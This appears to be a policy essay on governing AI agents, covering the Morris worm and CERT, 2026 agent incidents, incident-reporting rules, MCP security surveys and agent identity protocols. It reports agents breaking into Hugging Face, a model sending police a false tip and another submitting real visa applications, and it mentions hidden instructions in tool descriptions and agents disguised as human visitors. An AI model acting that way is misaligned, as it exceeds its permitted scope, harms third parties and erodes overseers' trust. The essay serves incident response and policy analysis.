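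The risks of recombinant DNA were easier to judge because researchers could test some of the feared accidents on mice. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on what potential terrorists intend, but people can test whether suppliers catch suspicious orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio supports for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

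These targets measure whether the safeguard works as designed, but not how many attacks it prevents. Publishing full test results would help honest buyers choose a good supplier, but it would also show attackers which suppliers are careless. Joshua and colleagues therefore want disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The new US policy's standardised reports of flagged orders could provide more evidence, but officials can't count each flagged order as a foiled attack because many will come from legitimate scientists.

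Common misuse of AI agents should be easier to measure. If agents were making 1,000 fraudulent bookings a month at a hotel chain and a new identity check cut that to 500, the chain would notice within weeks. It would still need to find out whether the fraudsters had moved to a competitor. For rare disasters, such as an agent that spreads itself across thousands of computers, regulators would have to rely mostly on tests, as they do with DNA suppliers.

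## From the Morris worm to the agent incidents of 2026

DNA suppliers agreed to screen orders before any known attack, but many people think that rules usually follow harm, and that rules for AI agents will probably come only after a serious accident. The Morris worm of 1988, the internet's first major worm, is a good test of this claim because it led within weeks to a new kind of organisation for handling computer emergencies. Accidents with AI agents in 2026 have prompted a similar effort.

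### Kingdon's policy window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained how such moments arise. He studied why US officials took up some issues and neglected others, and found three largely independent processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when all three coincide, and people with a proposal ready can then attach it to a current problem. The window tends to close quickly, as attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough.

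Paul David's window closes as users commit to a technology, while Kingdon's depends on political attention and can open at any stage of adoption. An accident can therefore make officials willing to act when the technology has already become hard to change.

Accidents don't always bring reform, either. In 1997 a small network's mistake disrupted much of the internet, but operators didn't adopt the secure routing protocol that researchers published three years later. People are more likely to remember accidents that led to reform, so accidents probably bring it less often than it seems.

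### The worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recounts that Morris only wanted to gauge the network's size. Because of a bug, the program overwhelmed the machines it reached. It infected about 6,000 computers, or roughly a tenth of the internet. Both figures are shaky, since the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that someone had guessed there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm had infected 10% of them.

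Nobody was in charge of the response to the Morris worm. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of computer emergency teams, describes two days of emails and speakerphone meetings between universities. People wondered whether a program offered as a fix was another virus, and whether a caller who claimed to be at MIT was really there. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning with advice on stopping the worm, but the clogged network delivered it too late to help. The response succeeded largely because enough of the researchers already knew each other.

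The Pentagon research agency DARPA, which had sponsored the internet, then asked an institute at Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). The agency and the institute started with only a handshake agreement. The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week, CERT's manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience in computer security.

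CERT's main service was a 24-hour phone line. Staff took down the details and passed them to an expert. They couldn't order anyone to fix a computer, but people who had just lived through the worm wanted the help. William Scherlis, who helped plan CERT, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that the center was also meant to be a safe place for institutions to share information they didn't want to make public.

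The accident did much less to change the internet itself. Slayton and Clarke explain that the internet's protocols, designed for a small community of researchers who trusted each other, were already hard to revise. So emergency teams repaired the damage instead of replacing the insecure network. Kingdon's window for policy change had opened, but David's window for changing the technology was already closing, even though the internet was tiny by today's standards.

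One important rule, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was in place before the worm. Congress passed it in 1986, and a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990. The law made it possible to punish the person responsible, but it gave victims no way to find out what was happening or whom to call.

### A slow network of emergency teams

CERT's founders expected other networks to need teams of their own, and another worm in 1989 showed why those teams had to cooperate. Experts at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors kept them from realising they were all looking at the same worm.

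In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed a group that they later renamed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Slayton and Clarke count 59 members as of September 1996, 42 of them American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010.

The main obstacle was trust. Teams shared details of unfixed weaknesses that attackers could have used. FIRST therefore required a new team to get a nomination from a member and approval from two-thirds of its steering committee. That was harder for teams in regions where few people knew a member. An IETF group published guidance in 1998 on how teams should describe their services and communicate securely, but teams still couldn't be sure that a particular team would follow it.

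When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to compile its members' reports into a global summary. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found a German team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

European teams responded by paying for a service to vet them. Trusted Introducer, launched in September 2000, listed teams that others recognised as legitimate and accredited those whose practices it had verified. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. An earlier attempt to run one coordination centre for Europe had ended in 1999, after some national teams complained that it was too top-down and competed with them. Asia-Pacific teams later set up a cheaper accreditation scheme with no membership fees. About 15 years after the worm, teams were organised in a patchwork of regional networks.

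CERT received 132 incident reports in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the figure because automated attacks had become so common that the count revealed little about their scope or effects. The internet had also grown enormously, so the rise doesn't mean that CERT failed, though the counts also can't show how much damage response teams prevented.

### Whose agents were they?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source five days later, on 21 July, although FAI writes that the truth emerged "weeks later" at a conference.

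Five days is fairly quick, but that speed depended on OpenAI noticing the activity and admitting to it. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents could be much harder to trace if the person behind them wants to stay anonymous, which is one reason they propose agent IDs.

A much smaller incident took longer to come to light. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. According to Anthropic, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

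Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). The authorities criticised the company for taking two months, but 81 days had passed since the tip. According to a White House statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic discovered this group of incidents in late September. If that group includes the police tip, Anthropic was unaware of the tip for about ten weeks and then took one or two more to tell the police. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened only the delay after discovery.

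Anthropic disclosed other cases at the same time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

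Even a developer that searches its own records can miss incidents. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three break-ins to real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company came across a batch of transcripts that the scan had left out. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic says it now has tools that automatically detect and block the kinds of behaviour in its October disclosure. It says they blocked every case in testing, but the tests used cases it had already found.

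On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies that reporting and correcting incidents was "not optional". A week later, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents. They moved quickly partly because they adapted existing cybersecurity guidance, much as Kingdon would expect.

California's law on AI incidents had been in force for more than six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The law covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Legislators had anticipated roughly the right kind of accident but set the threshold too high to cover the first big one. They can lower it without changing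 any protocol, so this mistake should be easy to correct.

FAI argues that society should treat accidents like these as a gift, as long as people can work out what happened. The Morris worm and the Hugging Face breach both revealed weaknesses before someone with worse intentions exploited them. That is a good reason to investigate accidents thoroughly, but not to wait for them, because the next one may do far more damage and a malicious operator won't publish an explanation five days later.

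### How common is deliberate misuse?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents during testing. Evidence about people who deliberately use agents to cause harm comes mainly from AI companies' threat reports, which describe accounts the companies have caught and closed.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work in the second campaign.

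OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. Many of them used ChatGPT to write propaganda or scam messages, not to run agents. In October 2026, Slashdot carried news that OpenAI had disrupted two more influence operations.

Official figures have a similar problem. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote in 2025 that AI-supported campaigns reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over information or access. That figure includes scams in which a chatbot was used to correct the grammar in an email. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a brief second-hand account on a software company's website, says that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked a cyberattack on a French blood bank in November 2026 to Chinese AI models.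 Even if that link is correct, it doesn't identify the attackers, because anyone can download many of those models.

These figures count organisations, networks and campaigns, but not the legitimate activity alongside them, so they don't give a rate of misuse. They also leave out misuse that a company failed to notice and misuse of models that people run on their own computers. A hotel that receives 200 fake bookings, for example, may record them as ordinary fraud without learning that an agent made them.

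The number of uncounted incidents could be large. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. It also cites a June 2026 University of Toronto study, which demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The study does not show that criminals are using such a worm.

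Criminals and state-backed groups misuse agents, sometimes on a large scale, but we can't tell from public evidence whether misuse is already widespread. The model deployment cards that Hadfield and colleagues propose would help a little. Companies could publish misuse statistics and the number of incidents they reported to police every quarter. If they also published total usage, outsiders could calculate a rate of detected misuse for hosted models.

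### What a reporting system for agents needs

Aviation shows how much harm a missing report can do. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

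With AI agents, the people who should file reports often hold different parts of the evidence. A hotel can see the fake bookings but not who is behind them. The agent's developer may have a transcript showing who gave the instructions but not know that the bookings were fake. Both need to be able to report, as do researchers and ordinary users. Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting because of developments in open models and agents, which may have no developer monitoring them.

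A report should contain enough detail to match the hotel's records with the developer's. The hotel could record the time, the network address, the account, any agent ID and what the agent did. The developer could add the model version, the instructions and the transcript. Both have to keep these records long enough to compare them. A website that deletes its logs after 30 days can't check them when a developer calls 81 days later.

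People also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), recommends keeping evidence and notifying affected parties and the government. It uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, and it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. The definition excludes actions that the operator or an attacker told the agent to take, so a complete tally of control incidents would still leave out deliberate misuse and prompt injection. Even the Philadelphia tip is borderline, because the instructions didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms.

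Some reports will be false, as the tip to the Philadelphia police was. Agents could also flood a reporting centre, by accident or on purpose. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided to stop paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A reporting centre could borrow from Trusted Introducer and give priority to organisations it has already checked, such as banks and large hotel chains. It could ask unknown reporters for a log extract that a developer can compare with its own records. It should still keep weak reports, because ten vague complaints from ten hotels may all concern the same agent.

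Finally, someone has to act on the reports. A centre would need a contact, reachable at any hour, at every large developer, and developers would have to be obliged to search their records and stop the agent if it's theirs. After the attack on Hugging Face, the centre could have asked all the large developers at once whether the agents were theirs. If an agent runs on a private computer, the centre might have to ask an internet provider to disconnect the computer, which is slower and needs legal authority.

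CERT could rely on voluntary cooperation because the people who called it wanted help, but an AI developer that reports its own agent may expose itself to a lawsuit. According to Emergent, the White House task force advised federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents. If that is accurate, the task force moved from threats to incentives in about five weeks. The aviation scheme offers similar protection, except for crimes and deliberate violations, and protection for AI companies would need comparable limits.

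### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

Several governments now require or request incident reports from AI developers. Only the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is specifically about agents.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
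| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House statement | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | No penalty announced |
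| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Companies that choose to follow it | Control incidents | None that binds | Voluntary |

More general laws on data breaches usually require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. Under EU law, for example, a hotel whose guests' passport details leak generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, even if it does not know whose agent took them.

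OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In the US, Hoefer reports that the task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. Meanwhile, companies still largely decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 30 November 2026).

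## The Model Context Protocol: adoption before security

When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, the specification didn't require remote servers to check who was using them. Rules for logging in and granting permission followed four months later, whereas email had no widely used sender checks for more than 20 years. A survey published in May 2026 still found more than 3,000 MCP servers that let anyone use their tools. This seems to be more because nobody had to follow the rules than because the rules came late.

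### One booking, from the model to the hotel and back

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three pieces of software. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chatbot. Inside it, a client manages the connection to a server, a program that offers tools. A local server runs on the user's own computer and shares that computer's protections, while a remote server is open to the internet and needs the same defences as any website.

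Suppose the hotel in Lisbon runs a remote server with two tools, one to search for rooms and one to book them.

1. The user connects the hotel's server to their AI application. If the server requires a login, the user signs in and approves the connection, and the client receives an access token, a temporary code that proves the approval. The approval page should show which application is asking and what it will be able to do.
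2. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the host passes their names and descriptions to the model. The server's operator writes these descriptions and could hide instructions in them, so the host shouldn't simply trust them.
3. The model asks to use the booking tool for certain dates. It can't contact the server itself, so the host can stop the request here. It should ask the user before doing anything that costs money.
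4. The client sends the request with the token. The server should check that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server and that it covers bookings as well as searches.
5. The server passes the booking to the hotel's reservation system, which should check that the server may act for this guest.
6. The result goes back through the client to the model. It may include text from strangers, such as guest reviews, so the host should check whatever the model wants to do next.

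Under the current version, the request in step 4 looks roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: book_room

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_room",
            "arguments": {"arrive": "2027-03-05", "nights": 2}}}
```

The hotel can enforce the check in step 4 but not the one in step 3. Its server can reply that it needs confirmation, and the client should then ask the user and resend the request with the answer. But the server can't verify that the answer came from a person.

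### Five versions in 20 months

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly connected applications to programs on the same computer, where a login would have added little. The March 2025 version introduced an authorisation framework based on OAuth, the system behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons (Model Context Protocol, 2025). OAuth gives an application a limited token, so the user doesn't have to hand over a password. OpenAI announced its support for MCP in the same month.

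| Date | Change to the specification | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version, with no required login | Anthropic releases MCP |
| March 2025 | Authorisation framework based on OAuth | OpenAI announces support |
| June 2025 | Tokens must name the server they are for | 8,401 projects in a study published that September |
| November 2025 | Applications can ask for extra permissions when they need them | 97 million downloads a month and over 10,000 public servers by December |
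| July 2026 | No sessions, and stricter login checks | Over 400 million downloads a month |

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

The July 2026 version made the biggest change by removing sessions. Previously, a client had to open a session and repeat the number the server gave it in every later request. A hotel chain with three server machines had to keep sending each client to the same machine or make all three share their session records. Now every request carries the information needed to answer it, so any machine can respond. The request's header also includes the name of the tool, as in the example above. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) points out that a gateway, a program that filters traffic before it reaches the server, can therefore limit each tool separately.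 For example, the hotel chain could let unfamiliar agents search for rooms but not book them.

This change broke compatibility with older software. When the maintainers announced the release candidate, they wrote that it "needed a clean break" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and they gave developers ten weeks to test the candidate before the final release. InfoQ calls the migration "real work" for teams whose servers depend on sessions. Nobody seems to have estimated the total work, which falls mostly on the people who run servers and write clients.

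The maintainers have also had to start replacing part of their original security framework. In March 2025 they recommended that servers let unfamiliar applications register automatically, since nobody could register every application with every server by hand. Zhou and colleagues later tested 119 servers that allowed this and found that 115 had too few checks on which applications they accepted. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for November 2025 recommends a different method, in which an application publishes a description of itself at its own web address. The Model Context Protocol (2026) change log for July 2026 deprecates automatic registration and requires at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it. InfoQ expects removal after summer 2027.

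### How much MCP is in use?

MCP's download figures come from its makers. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, gives 97 million a month for December 2025 and 110 million for April 2026, and notes that both are vendor figures. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number above 400 million, while the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post put it close to half a billion. These figures count downloads of development kits, which automated systems often download again each time they build or test a program, so the number of developers is much smaller.

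Server counts have risen too. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and Establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry held 49,562 records by 24 October.

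Many of these servers do very little. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of its 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan were missing from the next scan three days later. InfoQ repeats a consultant's story about a server that received 61 tool calls in three months, 58 of them from its owner's engineers.

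MCP is heavily used in some places. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in the July release post that agents made nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

### Servers without a login

Zhou and colleagues found servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines, and kept those that responded correctly to an MCP greeting. Padilla combined 11 sources, including code repositories and server directories. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled the official registry and Smithery, a commercial platform that hosts MCP servers.

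| Survey | Date | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% required no credentials, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Sohail | Published September 2026 | 76 | A login protected 94.6% of servers on Smithery and 50% elsewhere |

A fixed token or key works like a shared password. It's better than no authentication, but anyone who copies it can use it, and it gives each user no standard way to approve what an application may do.

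Padilla's 91.8% measures something different from the result from Zhou and colleagues, which looks much better. Padilla's figure includes servers with fixed credentials, and the study didn't test servers that answered with an authentication error, which excluded many with a working login. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential.

A server that only looks up public train times may not need a login. When Zhou and colleagues inspected a random sample of servers without logins, most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data. But one that a company had meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names and home or business addresses.

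Servers that require a login can still be insecure. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail had at least one weakness, and some of the weaknesses could have let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration and let outsiders complete a login.

Sohail's survey suggests that hosting platforms can do a lot to keep strangers out of the servers they host. Smithery puts one shared login in front of all its servers, and none of the 56 that Sohail reached let a stranger list their tools. Seven of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere did. The sample is tiny, and developers who choose Smithery may care more about security anyway. The paper also dates its measurements to June 2025, which looks wrong because the official registry's earliest records are from September 2025. Sohail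 says a drawback of the shared login is that it also stops outside researchers from checking the tools for hidden instructions.

A login also can't protect users from a server that changes after they approve it. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. In 40.6% of cases, the server's advertised description or address had changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were probably harmless edits, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record what each tool does, so a user who approved a room search tool last month can't check there whether the tool has changed.

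### Did the new version reach old servers?

None of these surveys rechecked the same servers to see whether more had added logins. But Wang and colleagues tracked how quickly the July 2026 version spread, which gives some idea of how long a change in the specification takes to reach servers already running.

Tool and infrastructure companies quickly announced support for the new protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* called adoption within days "unusually fast" for an open standard. But Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3 of 188 servers used the protocol about four weeks after its release.

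Wang and colleagues then chose 1,000 remote servers at random from the registry and sent each a greeting in the old protocol and one in the new, on 24 October and again on 24 November. Among servers that showed their version without a login, the share that supported only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%.

Part of that fall came from old servers going offline, including 46 on a single host. Of the 422 old-only servers that responded in both months, 27, or 6.4%, had added the new protocol, and 16 of those were under one domain. That share may be too high, because 17 of the 27 had responded to the new-style greeting in October by requiring a login, so they may already have supported the new version. Excluding all servers that responded this way, the figure is 10 out of 386, or 2.6%.

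If 6.4% of the remaining old-only servers added the new version each month, half of them would have it in under a year. At 2.6% a month, it would take more than two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the true one, or whether either will last. The new version mainly helps busy services with several machines, so a small hotel gains little by upgrading. Operators might install an urgent security fix faster than they install this version.

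Some servers still use much older versions of the protocol. In November, 523 servers accepted the old-style handshake. Of these, 103 responded with the March 2025 version and 17 with the original November 2024 version.

Wang and colleagues advise client developers to keep supporting the old protocol, because otherwise their users would lose access to most of these servers. But server operators have little reason to change as long as clients accept the old protocol. The specification sets no date for retiring old versions.

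### Too late, or repaired quickly?

Security arguably came too late to MCP. Unlike email's designers, MCP's designers had a well-known option in OAuth, which was more than a decade old in 2024. Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only enough of the login process to make a connection work, and treated security as an add-on. The Agentic AI Foundation itself writes that operational questions about MCP are "easier to answer early than to retrofit".

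On the other reading, MCP attracted users because it was simple, and its maintainers then repaired it quickly. According to the July release post, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, so requiring it from the start might have put many of them off. InfoQ quotes a developer who thinks MCP's core advantage was backing from AI companies, which gave people a strong reason to implement it. If so, its maintainers could perhaps have required more of developers and still seen it widely adopted.

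The dates fit the second reading better. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that new MCP-related code repositories peaked at 4,026 in March 2026, a year after the first authorisation rules. Most of the servers without a login were therefore probably built after those rules, so lock-in explains little of the problem.

A better explanation is that the rules are optional. Padilla notes that the specification doesn't require servers to use OAuth. It describes how a server should check permission if it does, but a server that checks nothing can still comply. Publishing the same optional rules in November 2024 might not have changed much.

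The companies behind the most popular AI applications could give MCP server operators a stronger reason to add logins by setting requirements, as Google and Yahoo did for email. If their applications refused to connect to servers that handle bookings or private records without a proper login, most operators would probably add one within weeks. The applications could still accept open servers for public information such as train times. Hosting platforms can set similar rules, but neither they nor the application companies control a private server that its owner connects to an open-source agent.

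It's also unclear how much harm the lack of logins has caused, because the surveys count open servers and possible weaknesses, not stolen records or fraudulent bookings.

### Who can change MCP?

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation on 9 December 2025. Besides MCP, it received an agent called goose from the payments company Block and AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents, from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding members at the platinum level, which costs $350,000: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation later added 97 members and appointed David Nalley of AWS to chair its governing board.

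Anthropic's donation of MCP changed who owns the project more than who decides what goes into it. Anthropic said at the time that the project's governance model "will remain unchanged", which leaves technical decisions with the maintainers, so a seat on the board doesn't give control of the protocol. PPC Land (2026) names the two lead maintainers as David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP and works at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky.

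Outsiders can still influence MCP. Anyone can submit a proposal publicly on GitHub, though it needs a sponsor to take it through review. AWS contributed an official extension for long-running tasks this way. Since July 2026, a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project's test suite covers it.

This process is easier for companies that employ engineers to work on MCP. A consumer group could propose requiring hosts to ask the user before every purchase, but it would have to find a sponsor and someone to write the tests. It would also be arguing with companies that may want purchases to take as few clicks as possible.

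Anyone who wants to change the protocol also has to start early. The Model Context Protocol maintainers plan to publish new versions on 30 March and 28 September 2027, and planning begins eight months before each one, so the best time to propose something for the September version is around the end of January. Most hotels will hear about that version months after the main decisions have been made.

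### A2A and the unsettled layers

Under Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for messages between agents, a hotel's agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. The guest's agent reads the card and asks for something, such as a late check-out. The two agents can then exchange messages until they settle the request.

IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025. Google announced a similar protocol, A2A, in April with more than 50 partner companies, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. In August IBM's team agreed to merge its protocol into A2A. The two had competed for less than five months, so few businesses can have built much on IBM's. A merger after several years would have left many more "angry orphans", Paul David's term for users stranded with a discarded standard.

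*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), a guest post that the Decentralized Identity Foundation published on 1 December, concludes that tool access and communication have largely converged on MCP and A2A, but identity and delegation have not converged. Many approaches compete to prove who an agent is and what its principal has allowed it to do, and none is clearly ahead.

| Layer | Question it answers | Position in late 2026 |
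|---|---|---|
| Tool access | How does an agent use a service? | Largely converged on MCP |
| Messaging | How do two agents talk to each other? | Largely converged on A2A |
| Discovery | How does an agent find another one? | No single protocol as of April 2026 |
| Identity | Which agent is making this request? | Several approaches, with Web Bot Auth ahead on downloads |
| Delegation | Who is it acting for, and what may it do? | Many approaches and no clear winner |

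The entry on discovery comes from Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026), whose publisher maintains one of the competing proposals.

Edwards also has a commercial interest, as chief executive of Authrty and cheqd, which work on digital identity. The Decentralized Identity Foundation promotes particular identity technologies. Both benefit if readers think the choice of identity technology is still open. But the post says that the most-used identity protocol, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, isn't built on the technologies the foundation promotes, which makes its account more credible.

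According to the post, Edwards compared GitHub stars, package downloads and programming activity as of 19 November 2026, and heavily announced protocols often weren't the widely used ones. The post doesn't give the numbers. For MCP, the downloads and the thousands of live servers independently support the conclusion. The evidence for A2A is weaker, because partner lists, stars and downloads show developer interest but not how many agents exchange messages.

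Developers have mostly converged on MCP, but they run several versions of it, and many haven't adopted its login rules. A hotel can therefore be fairly sure that a visiting agent can use its booking tool, but much less sure who sent the agent or whether that person agreed to pay.

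## Identifying agents and the people behind them

A hotel that receives a booking from an AI agent may want to know which agent it is, who it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Signed web requests can already show which company runs an agent. Proof of who sent the agent and what limits they set is much less common and raises harder questions about privacy and power.

An ordinary login shows why these questions need separate answers. If a hotel guest gives an agent their password, the hotel can tell whose account is in use, but not that software is using it or that the guest wanted the agent only to check a booking, not cancel it.

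Sometimes permission matters more than identity. A document hosted by the Decentralized Identity Foundation suggests replacing the question "Who are you?" with a request for proof that an action is authorised. A hotel key card works this way, opening one door until check-out for whoever carries it. But the card is little help in working out whom to charge if someone damages the room.

### Web Bot Auth

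Programs normally identify themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. Any program can send any string. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature, much as DKIM does for email.

1. The company that operates the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
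2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few details, such as the name of the website it is visiting and the time when the signature expires. It also includes the address of the operator's website.
3. The hotel's website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It rejects a signature that has expired or that names a different website.
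4. If the signature is valid, the website applies whatever rules it has for that operator. It can still refuse the request.

A signed request looks roughly like this:

```
GET /rooms?arrive=2027-03-05
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1798999940;expires=1799000000;
  keyid="k1";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(signature):
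```

Here "@authority" stands for the hotel's web address. An impostor can copy the operator's address into a request, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. Someone who intercepts the whole request could resend it to the same hotel, but only until it expires, in this case after one minute.

The protocol is still a draft. Meunier (2025) told IETF participants in May 2025 about two proposals based on an existing standard for signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) combined them, and in August 2026 an IETF working group replaced that document with its own. The group had aimed to submit a specification in April 2026 but was still working on the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), in September.

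A valid signature shows the hotel which operator's software sent the request. An operator can use the same key for millions of customers, so the signature doesn't identify the customer or show what the agent may do for them. It may not distinguish two running copies of the agent, whereas an agent ID would. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of their agent, including its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. Operators would write these descriptions themselves, so a hotel would have to decide whether to believe them.

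Of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. At least six did not disclose that they were AI and imitated the browser details and network addresses of human visitors. The index relied largely on public documentation, so some agents may do better than their developers' documents suggest.

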